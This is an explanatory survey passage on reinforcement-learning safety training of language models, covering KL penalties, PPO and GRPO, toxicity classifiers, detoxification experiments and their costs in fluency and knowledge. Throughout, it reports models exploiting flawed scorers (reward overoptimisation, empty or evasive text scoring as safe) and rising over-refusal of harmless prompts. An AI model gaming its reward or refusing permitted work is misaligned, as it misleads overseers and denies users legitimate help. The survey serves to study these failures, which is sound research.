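# Overoptimisation and loss of general ability when language models are trained for safety with reinforcement learning

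## How reinforcement learning makes a language model less harmful

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rating the results of its actions and making highly rated actions more frequent. Developers use it to reduce harmful text from language models, such as insults, threats and instructions for crimes. The model writes responses, an automatic scorer rates how safe they are, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, which usually reduces measured harm.

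The same training can damage the model. Pushed far enough, it may produce text that scores as safe but is useless, or good behaviour that appears only on the training prompts. The model may also lose some of its fluency, knowledge or reasoning skill, which researchers often call the alignment tax. Studies of this damage cover models from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, to the reasoning models of 2026, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nearly all of these studies use the same basic training loop and a fairly small set of measurements, and their results are hard to understand without knowing both.

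### The model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model is the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, uses this setup and starts the policy as an exact copy of the pretrained model.

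Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reduce toxic text from GPT-2. The state is the words so far, the action is the next word, and the reward arrives only after the last word. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts training a language model with training a controller for a robot or a game. For a language model, one prompt and one response make a complete episode, a single score covers the entire response, and the policy begins as a capable model instead of a random one. Loss of ability is a problem here because the model, unlike a randomly initialised controller, already has skills that training can destroy.

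### One training step

A step usually runs in this order:

1. The model samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch. Sampling is random, so the same prompt gives different responses.
2. A scorer assigns each response a number, the proxy reward r(x,y). It is a proxy because it stands in for what people want, which no program can measure directly.
3. The training code subtracts a penalty for drift away from the original model.
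4. It then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score the model normally gets on that prompt. The remainder is the response's advantage.
5. The optimiser raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The update follows the average of A(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), where A is the advantage (the response's score minus a baseline) and the gradient ∇log π points in the direction that makes response y more likely. If every response scores between 0.90 and 0.99, an update without a baseline pushes the probability of all of them up, and the model improves only because some pushes are slightly stronger than others. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prompt removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction. Faal and colleagues' baseline was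 the score of the response that GPT-2 gives when it always picks the most probable next word, so a sampled response needed a higher score than that to gain probability.

At no point does this loop supply a correct answer. It can only reweight responses that the model already produces.

### The penalty for drift

Let π0 be the reference model, the frozen copy from before training. The penalised reward, already in this form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, is

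R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)]

The logarithm is natural, so it is measured in nats. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and the coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. The table shows the calculation for two completions of the prompt "The new neighbour is", using invented numbers and β = 0.1.

| Completion | r | log π | log π0 | Log ratio | R |
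|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: "an idiot who should get out of town" | −2.0 | −42 | −36 | −6 | −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4 |
| Harmless: "moving in on Saturday with two cats" | +1.5 | −25 | −33 | +8 | 1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7 |

Training has already made the toxic completion about 400 times less likely (e⁶) and the harmless one about 3,000 times more likely (e⁸). The penalty adds 0.6 to the toxic completion's reward and subtracts 0.8 from the harmless one's, which pulls both towards their original probabilities regardless of their content. With a baseline halfway between the two rewards, the advantages are −1.05 and +1.05, compared with −1.75 and +1.75 without the penalty. Training still moves the model in the safe direction, but the advantages are 40% smaller.

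Training stops favouring the harmless response over the toxic one only when their log ratios differ by 3.5/0.1 = 35 nats. More generally, Lambert shows that the policy that maximises the penalised reward is π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A gap of 35 nats multiplies the odds of harmless over toxic by more than 10¹⁵. So a small β does not hold a policy near its starting point if training runs long enough, and in practice how far the policy moves depends partly on when training stops. Faal and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training, starting at 0.1 and raising or lowering it by up to 1% per update to keep the divergence near 18 nats.

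Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however few they are. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse and treats the penalty as the obvious remedy, though it sacrifices some reward. Faal and colleagues add that the penalty protects fluency and keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text on which the scorer was trained. However, the penalty depends only on the size of the change, so a ten-nat change that removes slurs is penalised as much as one that makes the text ungrammatical.

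### PPO, GRPO, adapters and best-of-n

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits the size of each update. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and the token stops contributing to the update once this ratio has moved outside a narrow range in the intended direction. Faal and colleagues used a range from 0.9 to 1.1. The KL penalty instead limits how far the model moves from its starting point over the whole of training. PPO normally takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the final score at each token.

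GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the band and drops the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and computes each advantage from the group itself:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose eight responses to a prompt are scored 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and six are safe. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each safe response has an advantage of 0.58 and each unsafe one −1.73. If the responses are all safe or all unsafe, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses as 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G, where p is the probability of a safe response and G is the group size. For groups of eight, that chance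 is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01. In the paper's preliminary experiment on harmful prompts, half of the groups were entirely unsafe, so the prompts most in need of correction often gave no signal.

A yes-or-no reward stops contributing to training on prompts the model has mastered. A graded score can keep driving training long after the differences between responses have stopped being meaningful, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Two responses that a classifier scores at 0.010 and 0.012 for toxicity receive nearly the same advantages, plus one and minus one, as two that it scores at 0.1 and 0.9. GRPO also handles drift differently. It usually puts the KL term in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and according to Lambert many training set-ups for reasoning models now omit the term.

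A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces the number of parameters that training can change. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, and the model adds their product to the frozen matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. An adapter narrows the kinds of change that training can make but does not limit how far the outputs drift.

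Best-of-n involves no training. The model samples n responses, the scorer ranks them, and the user receives the top one. The KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the model's ordinary outputs is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16, compared with the 18 nats that Faal and colleagues allowed. Researchers can use best-of-n to study overoptimisation separately from loss of ability. Choosing the top-scoring response can exploit the scorer's mistakes, but the model cannot lose skills because its parameters don't change.

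### Where the reward comes from

Four kinds of scorer are common in this work. A toxicity classifier gives a text a toxicity score. Faal and colleagues trained theirs on Jigsaw's collection of about 1.8 million online comments, counting a comment as toxic when at least half of its human raters had labelled it toxic. A preference model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses, then predicts which response people would prefer. A rule is a fixed check, such as whether a response contains a word from a blocklist. A model acting as judge is another language model that grades responses using written instructions.

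Toxicity classifiers and preference models both make characteristic errors, which a language model can learn to exploit during training. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) note in *RealToxicityPrompts* that toxicity classifiers rely on swearwords and slurs, and overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Training on such a score rewards a model for avoiding mention of these identities. Faal and colleagues tried to counter this by also training their classifier to identify the gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation that a comment mentions. According to Lambert, preference models can favour long and confident answers that help no more than short ones.

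A reward that covers only safety has a simpler flaw, which is that an empty response counts as perfectly safe. *GLaM* (2021), for example, gave empty continuations a toxicity of zero when evaluating Google's language model. Chen and colleagues address this problem by rewarding responses to harmful and harmless prompts by different criteria. They apply the drift penalty only on harmless prompts, where the original behaviour is worth keeping.

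### Measuring harmful output

For toxic text the usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, the data set that Gehman and colleagues released with their paper of that name. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The first half, about twelve tokens on average, is the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates each from 0 to 1. Two summary figures follow:

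- Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2, the average maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones, and the toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48. A rate of about 2.6% per continuation, equal across prompts, would be enough to produce the 0.48. Both measures describe the worst case and rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, so Faal and colleagues' results from 20 samples per prompt are not directly comparable with results from 25. Some studies instead report the share of outputs flagged as toxic, which does not rise with the number of samples.

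Perspective API measures toxicity less reliably than its wide use implies. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements on two samples of 100 texts. Agreement was 88% and the correlation 0.83 on human writing, but these fell to 80% and 0.65 on text from GPT-2. The score was thus less reliable on machine-written text, which is what reinforcement learning optimises. Gehman and colleagues also read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised it on a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text.

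Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the service without announcing each change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues in which about 10,000 of the benchmark's prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Part of a drop in toxicity between two papers may therefore be due to different scoring dates. *Whispering Experts* (2024) avoided this problem by using its own fixed classifier. The service will stop after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements after that.

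Researchers now mostly test chat and reasoning models by sending them requests for harmful help, often disguised, and reporting the percentage of harmful responses.

### Measuring utility

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity in two tests. The first computes the trained model's perplexity on ordinary human text to check whether the model still predicts language well. This text should be harmless, because a detoxified model ought to have a higher perplexity on toxic text. The second computes a separate model's perplexity on the trained model's outputs to check whether they are fluent, although dull, repetitive output can also score as very fluent.

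The proportion of distinct n-grams shows how repetitive a model's outputs are. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the proportion is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. If a model answers every prompt with the same stock sentence, the proportion is close to zero. Longer outputs naturally repeat more phrases, so comparisons need outputs of similar length.

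MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college physics. Random guessing would get about 25% right. Studies of reasoning models tend to use harder tests, mostly in competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A model should refuse to give a bomb recipe but should answer a question about how to kill a computer process, so a high rate is good only on harmful prompts. The refusal rate on harmless prompts is called over-refusal, and researchers often measure it on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) counted refusals by searching for openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" and confirmed the method by hand on 200 responses, but the search works only for models that word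 their refusals in those ways.

Combined scores can hide an increase in refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) and Chen and colleagues both average the rate of harmful responses on three tests with the refusal rate on XSTest. In one run by Chen and colleagues, plain GRPO improved this average for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 39.1% to 16.1%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

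### Three causes of lost utility

Papers often use one name for several kinds of damage. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "alignment tax" for both a model becoming "overly cautious, evasive" and a model losing proficiency at general tasks. These problems have different causes and require different measurements to detect.

In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward improves at first and then gets worse, because the model has learned to satisfy a scorer that measures the wrong thing. Comparing two measures of the same outputs can reveal the problem. Suppose the training classifier flags 5% of outputs halfway through a run and 2% at the end, while human raters flag 6% and then 9%. A final test that reuses the training classifier would not reveal this increase in harm, however many prompts it included.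 Hartmann and colleagues describe the circular use of Perspective API to filter, label and grade text as "rewarding errors rather than catching them".

Overfitting can happen even when the scorer has no faults. The model has fitted the particular prompts it trained on, so it does worse on new prompts by the same measure, as when the classifier flags 2% of outputs on the training prompts and 12% on new ones. Lambert makes the same distinction between overfitting, where the model fails to generalise, and overoptimisation, where it generalises well but towards a goal that was not quite right.

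Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the reward does not measure. For example, a model's MMLU score may fall from 68% to 61% even when the classifier and the human raters agree that the model has become safer on both old and new prompts. To detect this loss, researchers need to run the same test of unrelated abilities before and after training, under the same conditions.

Real cases can mix the three. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. Training a policy against one reward model also raised its score from the other until about 150,000 samples, after which further gains on the first no longer raised the second score. For the policy, this is overoptimisation, because the two reward models score the same outputs differently. The cause may be that a reward model had earlier overfitted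 its half of the data.

A lower benchmark score can also result from refusals rather than forgetting. A model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a dangerous topic will lose marks on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security even if it retains the knowledge needed to answer them. To distinguish the two causes, someone has to read the wrong answers and count the refusals.

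## Detoxification experiments that use a toxicity classifier as the reward

Detoxification is the simplest use of reinforcement learning for safety, because the reward is just a toxicity classifier's score. In experiments since 2022, this training has consistently lowered measured toxicity, in the earliest cases by a factor of ten or more. Fewer of these experiments include careful tests of what else changes, and the classifier makes mistakes that training can pass on to the model.

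### How far toxicity falls

Faal and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using their own classifier as the reward, and then tested it with Perspective API. They sampled 20 continuations per prompt. On 2,000 toxic prompts, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17. On 2,000 non-toxic prompts, the share fell from 23% to 0.5%. The best of the older methods they tried, which continues GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic text, lowered the share to 45% on the toxic prompts and 14% on the others.

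Because the training and test classifiers were different, the model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of the training classifier. But the two are related: Jigsaw runs Perspective and also released the comments on which Faal and colleagues trained their classifier, so these figures would not reveal a mistake that both classifiers make.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective itself as the reward and trained a larger model, GPT-2-large, on 85,000 prompts. Their algorithm, also called Quark, replaces PPO's advantages with a sorting procedure. It repeats three steps:

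1. **Explore.** The model writes a continuation for each training prompt, Perspective scores it, and the program adds it to a growing pool.
2. **Sort.** The program ranks the pool by reward and cuts it into five equal groups, or quantiles. Each group has its own reward token, an extra symbol in the model's vocabulary.
3. **Learn.** The model trains by ordinary next-token prediction on samples from all five groups, with the matching reward token in front of each prompt.

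Quark draws its first pool of samples from the original model. In later rounds it puts the top group's token in front of every prompt when it collects new samples, so the pool improves. It also puts this token in front of every prompt at test time. PPO lowers the probability of bad samples, whereas Quark keeps training on them under a different token, which it never uses to generate text.

For a sample y from group k, with reward token r_k, training maximises

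log π(y|x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL_t(π0 ‖ π)

where KL_t compares the two models' predictions for token t and β is 0.05. The usual PPO penalty averages over what the policy writes. This one averages over what the reference model would write, so the policy pays heavily for ruling out words that the original model considered likely.

Lu and colleagues also trained a PPO baseline with a KL penalty. The table gives their results on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each, and on WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts not used in training. They measured the perplexity of the outputs with a larger model, GPT2-XL.

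| Test | Measure | GPT-2-large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Average maximum toxicity | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| | Chance of a toxic output in 25 | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| | Output perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| | Distinct two-word sequences | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| WritingPrompts | Average maximum toxicity | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| | Chance of a toxic output in 25 | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
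| | Output perplexity | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |
| | Distinct two-word sequences | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Toxicity fell about as far on the story prompts as on the kind used in training, which is good evidence against overfitting to the training prompts. The size of the fall is less certain, because Lu and colleagues took the GPT-2 figures from an earlier paper and scored their own models between January and May 2022, and Jigsaw may have changed Perspective in between. Even if rescoring halved GPT-2's 0.520, PPO's figure would still be about six times lower. The gap between PPO and Quark is much smaller, and Lu and colleagues did too few runs to show whether it is more than chance.

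Perspective provided both the reward and the test scores here, so human judgement matters more than usual. Lu and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations for 100 prompts and asked which was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Raters chose Quark's text in 21% of comparisons with GPT-2 and GPT-2's in 7%. When Quark was compared with PPO, raters chose each model's text in 12% of comparisons on RealToxicityPrompts. On the story prompts, they chose Quark's in 15% and PPO's in 8%.

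Quark also tied at 12% with the model that had only continued its pretraining on non-toxic text. By Perspective's scores, that model had a 0.360 chance of producing a toxic output in 25 samples, about ten times Quark's 0.035. The two results are compatible because single continuations are rarely toxic. If the risk is equal across prompts, about 1.8% of that model's continuations are toxic and about 0.14% of Quark's, so raters who compare one continuation from each will nearly always see two that Perspective would score as non-toxic. The human ratings therefore support the drop in toxicity from GPT-2, but they cannot be used to rank the detoxified models by how often they produce toxic text.

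### The cost in fluency and variety

The loss in text quality looks modest in these runs. PPO raised the perplexity of GPT-2-large's output by 26% and Quark by 10%, and both slightly reduced variety. Raters noticed no loss from Quark. They called its text more fluent than GPT-2's in 26% of comparisons and less fluent in 19%.

In the same paper, Lu and colleagues found that output quality suffered more when they trained on only the top fifth of the pool instead of all five groups. On their validation prompts, the chance of a toxic output fell from 0.035 to 0.014, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115, the lowest in the paper, so this model would look best on toxicity alone. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the proportion of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the sequences in the top group.

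Faal and colleagues got a more extreme result when they removed the KL penalty from PPO. Their model continued "I see a Black woman with" by repeating "the relationship with" until it reached the length limit. After other prompts it repeated fragments such as "cour" or "prec". This output is useless, though not insulting. They print five examples without scores, so it is unclear how common such output was or how the classifier rated it.

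Removing Quark's KL penalty raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 13.3 and barely changed toxicity. This is probably because Quark trains on whole samples of the model's own recent writing, most of it ordinary text, which keeps the model fluent even without the penalty. That would also explain why fluency suffered so much when Lu and colleagues discarded four of the five groups. Fluency therefore depends on the whole training method, of which the KL coefficient β is only one part.

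Averages can also hide a loss on one kind of prompt. Faal and colleagues measured perplexity on prompts from BOLD, a set of sentence openings about people of different genders, ethnic groups and religions. For six of the seven prompt groups, the detoxified model's perplexity was within 10% of GPT-2's, and for four it was lower. On prompts about religion, it rose by a third, from 71 to 95. For the model that had continued its pretraining on non-toxic text, it rose only to 77.

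### The cost in knowledge and common sense

Lu and colleagues say that Quark does not sacrifice general language understanding, but their detoxification tests look only at generated text, which can be fluent even if the model has forgotten things. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues also ran benchmarks in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024). They trained Llama-7B and Falcon-7B on equal amounts of Wikipedia text and ToxiGen, a machine-generated data set of mostly implicit hate speech. Their method does not use reinforcement learning, but they compared it with a simple policy-gradient baseline whose reward was the ToxiGen classifier's confidence that a text was harmless.

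The method changes the probability of each next token. A small auxiliary network estimates the chance that the finished text will pass the classifier if the model chooses that token. The method multiplies the model's own probability by this chance, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and texts that continue with them pass 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the new probabilities are about 0.45 and 0.55. The model is then trained towards these adjusted probabilities. An "adaptive" version does this only on the ToxiGen data, and on Wikipedia text it trains the model back towards its original predictions.

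| Llama-7B | Toxic outputs (%) | MMLU (%) | Common-sense reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Toxic examples removed from the data | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Controlled fine-tuning | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Controlled fine-tuning, adaptive | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 |

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the toxic outputs but lowered scores by 1.5 points on MMLU and 2.4 on common-sense reasoning. Some of that loss may come from the training data, since training on the filtered data alone reduced each score by half a point. Meng and colleagues also varied the strength of the pull in the adaptive method and plotted toxicity against common-sense accuracy. At the same level of toxicity, their method kept more accuracy than any of the alternatives. In the table, however, it leads reinforcement learning by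 only 0.3 points on MMLU and 0.4 on common sense, and a second run could reverse gaps of that size.

Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because both versions train on the same data and remove about the same amount of toxicity. The version that preserves the original model's predictions on Wikipedia text scores 3.5 points higher on MMLU, so most of the plain version's MMLU loss was avoidable.

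Falcon-7B shows a similar pattern on common sense, where reinforcement learning reduced toxic outputs from 14.0% to 9.8% and accuracy from 76.1% to 74.4%. Its MMLU scores are weak evidence about lost ability because the original model scored 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for a drop.

Detoxification might also damage a model's ability to recognise toxic text, which a content moderator would need. Meng and colleagues tested this with their own control method. Ordinary fine-tuning on Jigsaw's labelled comments improved Llama-7B's detection score from 0.91 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but raised the average toxicity of its output from 0.315 to 0.344. When they added their method, detection reached 0.96 and toxicity fell to 0.288, so a model can learn to recognise toxic language while producing less of it. The experiment did not test reinforcement learning,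 so it is unknown whether training on a classifier reward would do as well.

### Rare toxic outputs

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, and these samples become rarer as training succeeds. If one output in 10,000 is toxic and each training step draws 64 samples, a toxic one will appear about once every 156 steps. At that rate, a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day would still give hundreds of toxic answers daily.

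Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, proposed a remedy called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to find the policy's remaining bad outputs. The second model aims at the distribution

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−b·r(x,y))

which favours outputs that have a low reward r but are still fairly likely under the policy π. A larger b puts more weight on the low rewards. The program samples from the second model, reweights the samples to match σ more closely, and lowers the policy's probability of producing them. It adds this to an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. A coefficient α sets the balance between the two, and α = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

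Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a problem small enough for exact calculation. DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The researchers counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a list made up mostly of swearwords, and added up the probability of all such outputs. PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, quickly reduced this probability, then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and ended far lower, with almost the same average reward. Reducing rare toxic outputs did no apparent harm here, but two-token completions are too short to show much loss of quality.

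The larger tests used chat models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, with general reward models instead of a toxicity classifier. Zhao and colleagues compared average return, meaning reward minus a drift penalty, with the share of outputs that scored below a very low threshold. Under every method, lowering that share further also reduced average return. RePULSe offered a better trade-off than the other methods, especially where bad outputs were already rare.

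RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so it made half as many policy updates in a comparison with equal sampling. It still did better when the drift penalty was strong and training had nearly converged. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did much worse after two passes through the data than ordinary reinforcement learning did after four. Zhao and colleagues expect the advantage to return with longer training, but they lacked the computing power to check. The larger tests used the same reward model to train the policies and to decide which outputs were bad, so they cannot rule out gains that come from exploiting its errors.

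### Scoring the result with a separate classifier

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, took more care over this problem. They used PPO to detoxify GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, through a LoRA adapter. The reward was the raw "not hate" output of a hate-speech classifier, before its conversion to a probability. Unlike a probability, this output has no upper limit, so the reward could keep rising after the model's text was already plainly harmless. To guard against exploitation of that score, they tested the model with another classifier and different prompts. Training prompts were 10 to 15 tokens long, while the 200 test prompts were toxic Wikipedia comments of up to 2,000 characters.

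The experiment was mainly a test of a method for filtering training samples. The method runs PPO for two rounds, estimates how each sample affected the resulting policy, discards the most harmful 10% and repeats the two rounds with the rest. By the separate classifier's score, the filtered run was less toxic than ordinary PPO through most of training, and it reached the same toxicity more than three times as fast.

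Liu and colleagues also compared the two models at equal toxicity, which is a fairer test of side effects than comparing them at the end of training. The filtered model had a median perplexity of 43.4, against 50.5 for the baseline, and its proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.79, against 0.72. There were only three runs of each, and the standard errors on perplexity were 2.6 and 5.3, so that difference may be chance. The difference in variety is clearer. If it is real, models can reach the same toxicity with different amounts of damage, depending on the choice of training samples. The comparison leaves out the original GPT-Neo, so we cannot tell from it how much quality either model lost.

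The separate classifier comes from DaNLP, a toolkit for processing Danish, but the Wikipedia comments are in English. Its accuracy on English is doubtful, so it may not be a good check on the first classifier.

### Safe text that has lost its meaning

A toxicity classifier does not measure whether a text makes sense, answers a question or stays on topic. A general reward model can measure some of this. Zhao and colleagues found that theirs usually gave low scores to nonsense and irrelevant text. When a toxicity classifier is the only reward, the drift penalty is the only part of the training objective that can keep the text useful.

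Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, put meaning into the reward. Their task was to rewrite a toxic comment politely without changing its point. For an original comment s and a rewrite o, the reward was

R(s,o) = λ·NonToxic(o) + Sim(s,o)

The reward adds NonToxic, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is harmless, to Sim, a measure of how close its meaning is to the original, with λ setting the balance between them. With λ = 1 and invented scores, a refusal might get 0.99 for safety and 0.10 for similarity, totalling 1.09, while a faithful rewrite might get 0.95 and 0.85, totalling 1.80. A reward for safety alone would favour the refusal.

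The results fit this reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test comments before any training, and 99 after GRPO with the combined reward. Yu and colleagues got much better results by first fine-tuning the model on a filtered sample of human rewrites and then applying GRPO. Classifiers that were not part of the reward classified 96.0% of the resulting rewrites as non-toxic, compared with 86.1% after fine-tuning on all the human examples without GRPO. Similarity to the original comments was nearly the same, at 82.4 compared with 83.1.

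Rewarding the models for preserving meaning protected meaning, but fluency was not part of the reward and it fell. A grammar classifier accepted 93.1% of the fine-tuned Llama model's rewrites before GRPO and 88.4% after. For a Qwen model of similar size, the acceptance rate fell from 90.2% to 87.3%. The loss was less consistent on two data sets from outside the training material, where the Llama model's fluency fell by 3.1 and 0.2 points, while Qwen's rose on one and stayed level on the other.

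### Toxicity that the classifier misses

Some text is insulting without any offensive words, such as "She's very logical, for a woman". A classifier that relies on slurs and swearwords may rate it as harmless. Training then doesn't penalise it, and could even replace open insults with veiled ones.

Yu and colleagues report that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly. They blame a shortage of such examples in the training data and add that the harm can be too subtle even for human annotators to spot. Their models also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. On one outside data set containing web links, usernames and emojis, only 71% of Llama's rewrites and 74% of Qwen's were judged non-toxic.

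Meng and colleagues used Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier, which is meant to catch implied hate. In one of their experiments, reinforcement learning cut the share of outputs that the ToxiGen classifier labelled toxic from 23.0% to 12.3%, and lowered the average Perspective score on a separate set of prompts from 0.315 to 0.269. But they measured each result with the same classifier they had used as the reward. They do not report results from the ToxiGen classifier for the Perspective-trained model, which would have shown whether removing open insults also removes implied ones.

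### Harmless mentions of minority groups

Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that false alarms are common when a text mentions groups that are often targets of abuse. Reinforcement learning can turn a small bias like this into a large change in what the model writes. Suppose a classifier gives "My brother is gay" a reward 0.3 lower than "My brother is tall", and the KL coefficient is 0.1. If training fully optimises the KL-penalised reward, the odds of the first sentence relative to the second fall by a factor of e³, or about 20.

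Two studies from 2021 found such damage in the detoxification methods of the time. According to Faal and colleagues' summary, Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at handling the language of marginalised groups, and that stronger detoxification increased the bias. Welbl and colleagues found that the models covered these groups and the dialects associated with them less well. Both studies predate the PPO and Quark experiments, so they show that the risk is real but don't measure its size under reinforcement learning.

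Extra training on identity mentions raised the share of toxic comments that Faal and colleagues' classifier caught from 71% to 90%, and the share of comments it flagged that were in fact toxic from 83% to 89%. Training a language model with this classifier as the reward lowered the chance of a toxic output on BOLD prompts for every group, from between 37% and 52% to between 1.8% and 3.4%. The improvement varied by group, and prompts about Asian Americans went from almost the lowest rate before training to the highest afterwards.

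These figures do not show whether the detoxified model still writes about minority groups as readily as before. A model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Islam would also get a low toxicity score. The higher perplexity on religious prompts may reflect some loss of this kind, but it does not show what the model stopped saying. A direct test would count how often the model mentions each group before and after training, and have people from those groups judge the text. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases, and their human raters judged only toxicity, relevance and fluency.

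## Reinforcement learning on the test classifier as an upper-bound reference

A detoxification method that uses few resources is hard to judge without knowing how much improvement is possible. Lowering the share of toxic outputs from 23% to 13% is a good result if no method gets below 12%, but a poor one if a method with more resources could reach 2%. To estimate the limit, researchers sometimes train another model by reinforcement learning with the test classifier itself as the reward. They call this model an oracle or an upper-bound reference. Developers cannot train on the final test this way in practice, because they want to satisfy people and cannot collect people's verdicts on every future output during training.

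The comparison gives a simple measure of success:

share of attainable improvement = (T0 − T) / (T0 − T_ref)

Here T0 is the toxicity rate of the original model, T is the rate under the method being evaluated, and T_ref is the rate of the reference. If these rates are 23%, 13% and 8%, the method achieves two-thirds of the attainable improvement. If the reference is badly trained, T_ref is too high and the method looks better than it is.

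### LinEAS, a method that needs 64 sentences

In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) used a reference of this kind to test LinEAS, a method they developed at Apple. LinEAS adjusts the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, without changing its weights. It learns the adjustments from 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences in Jigsaw's comment dataset.

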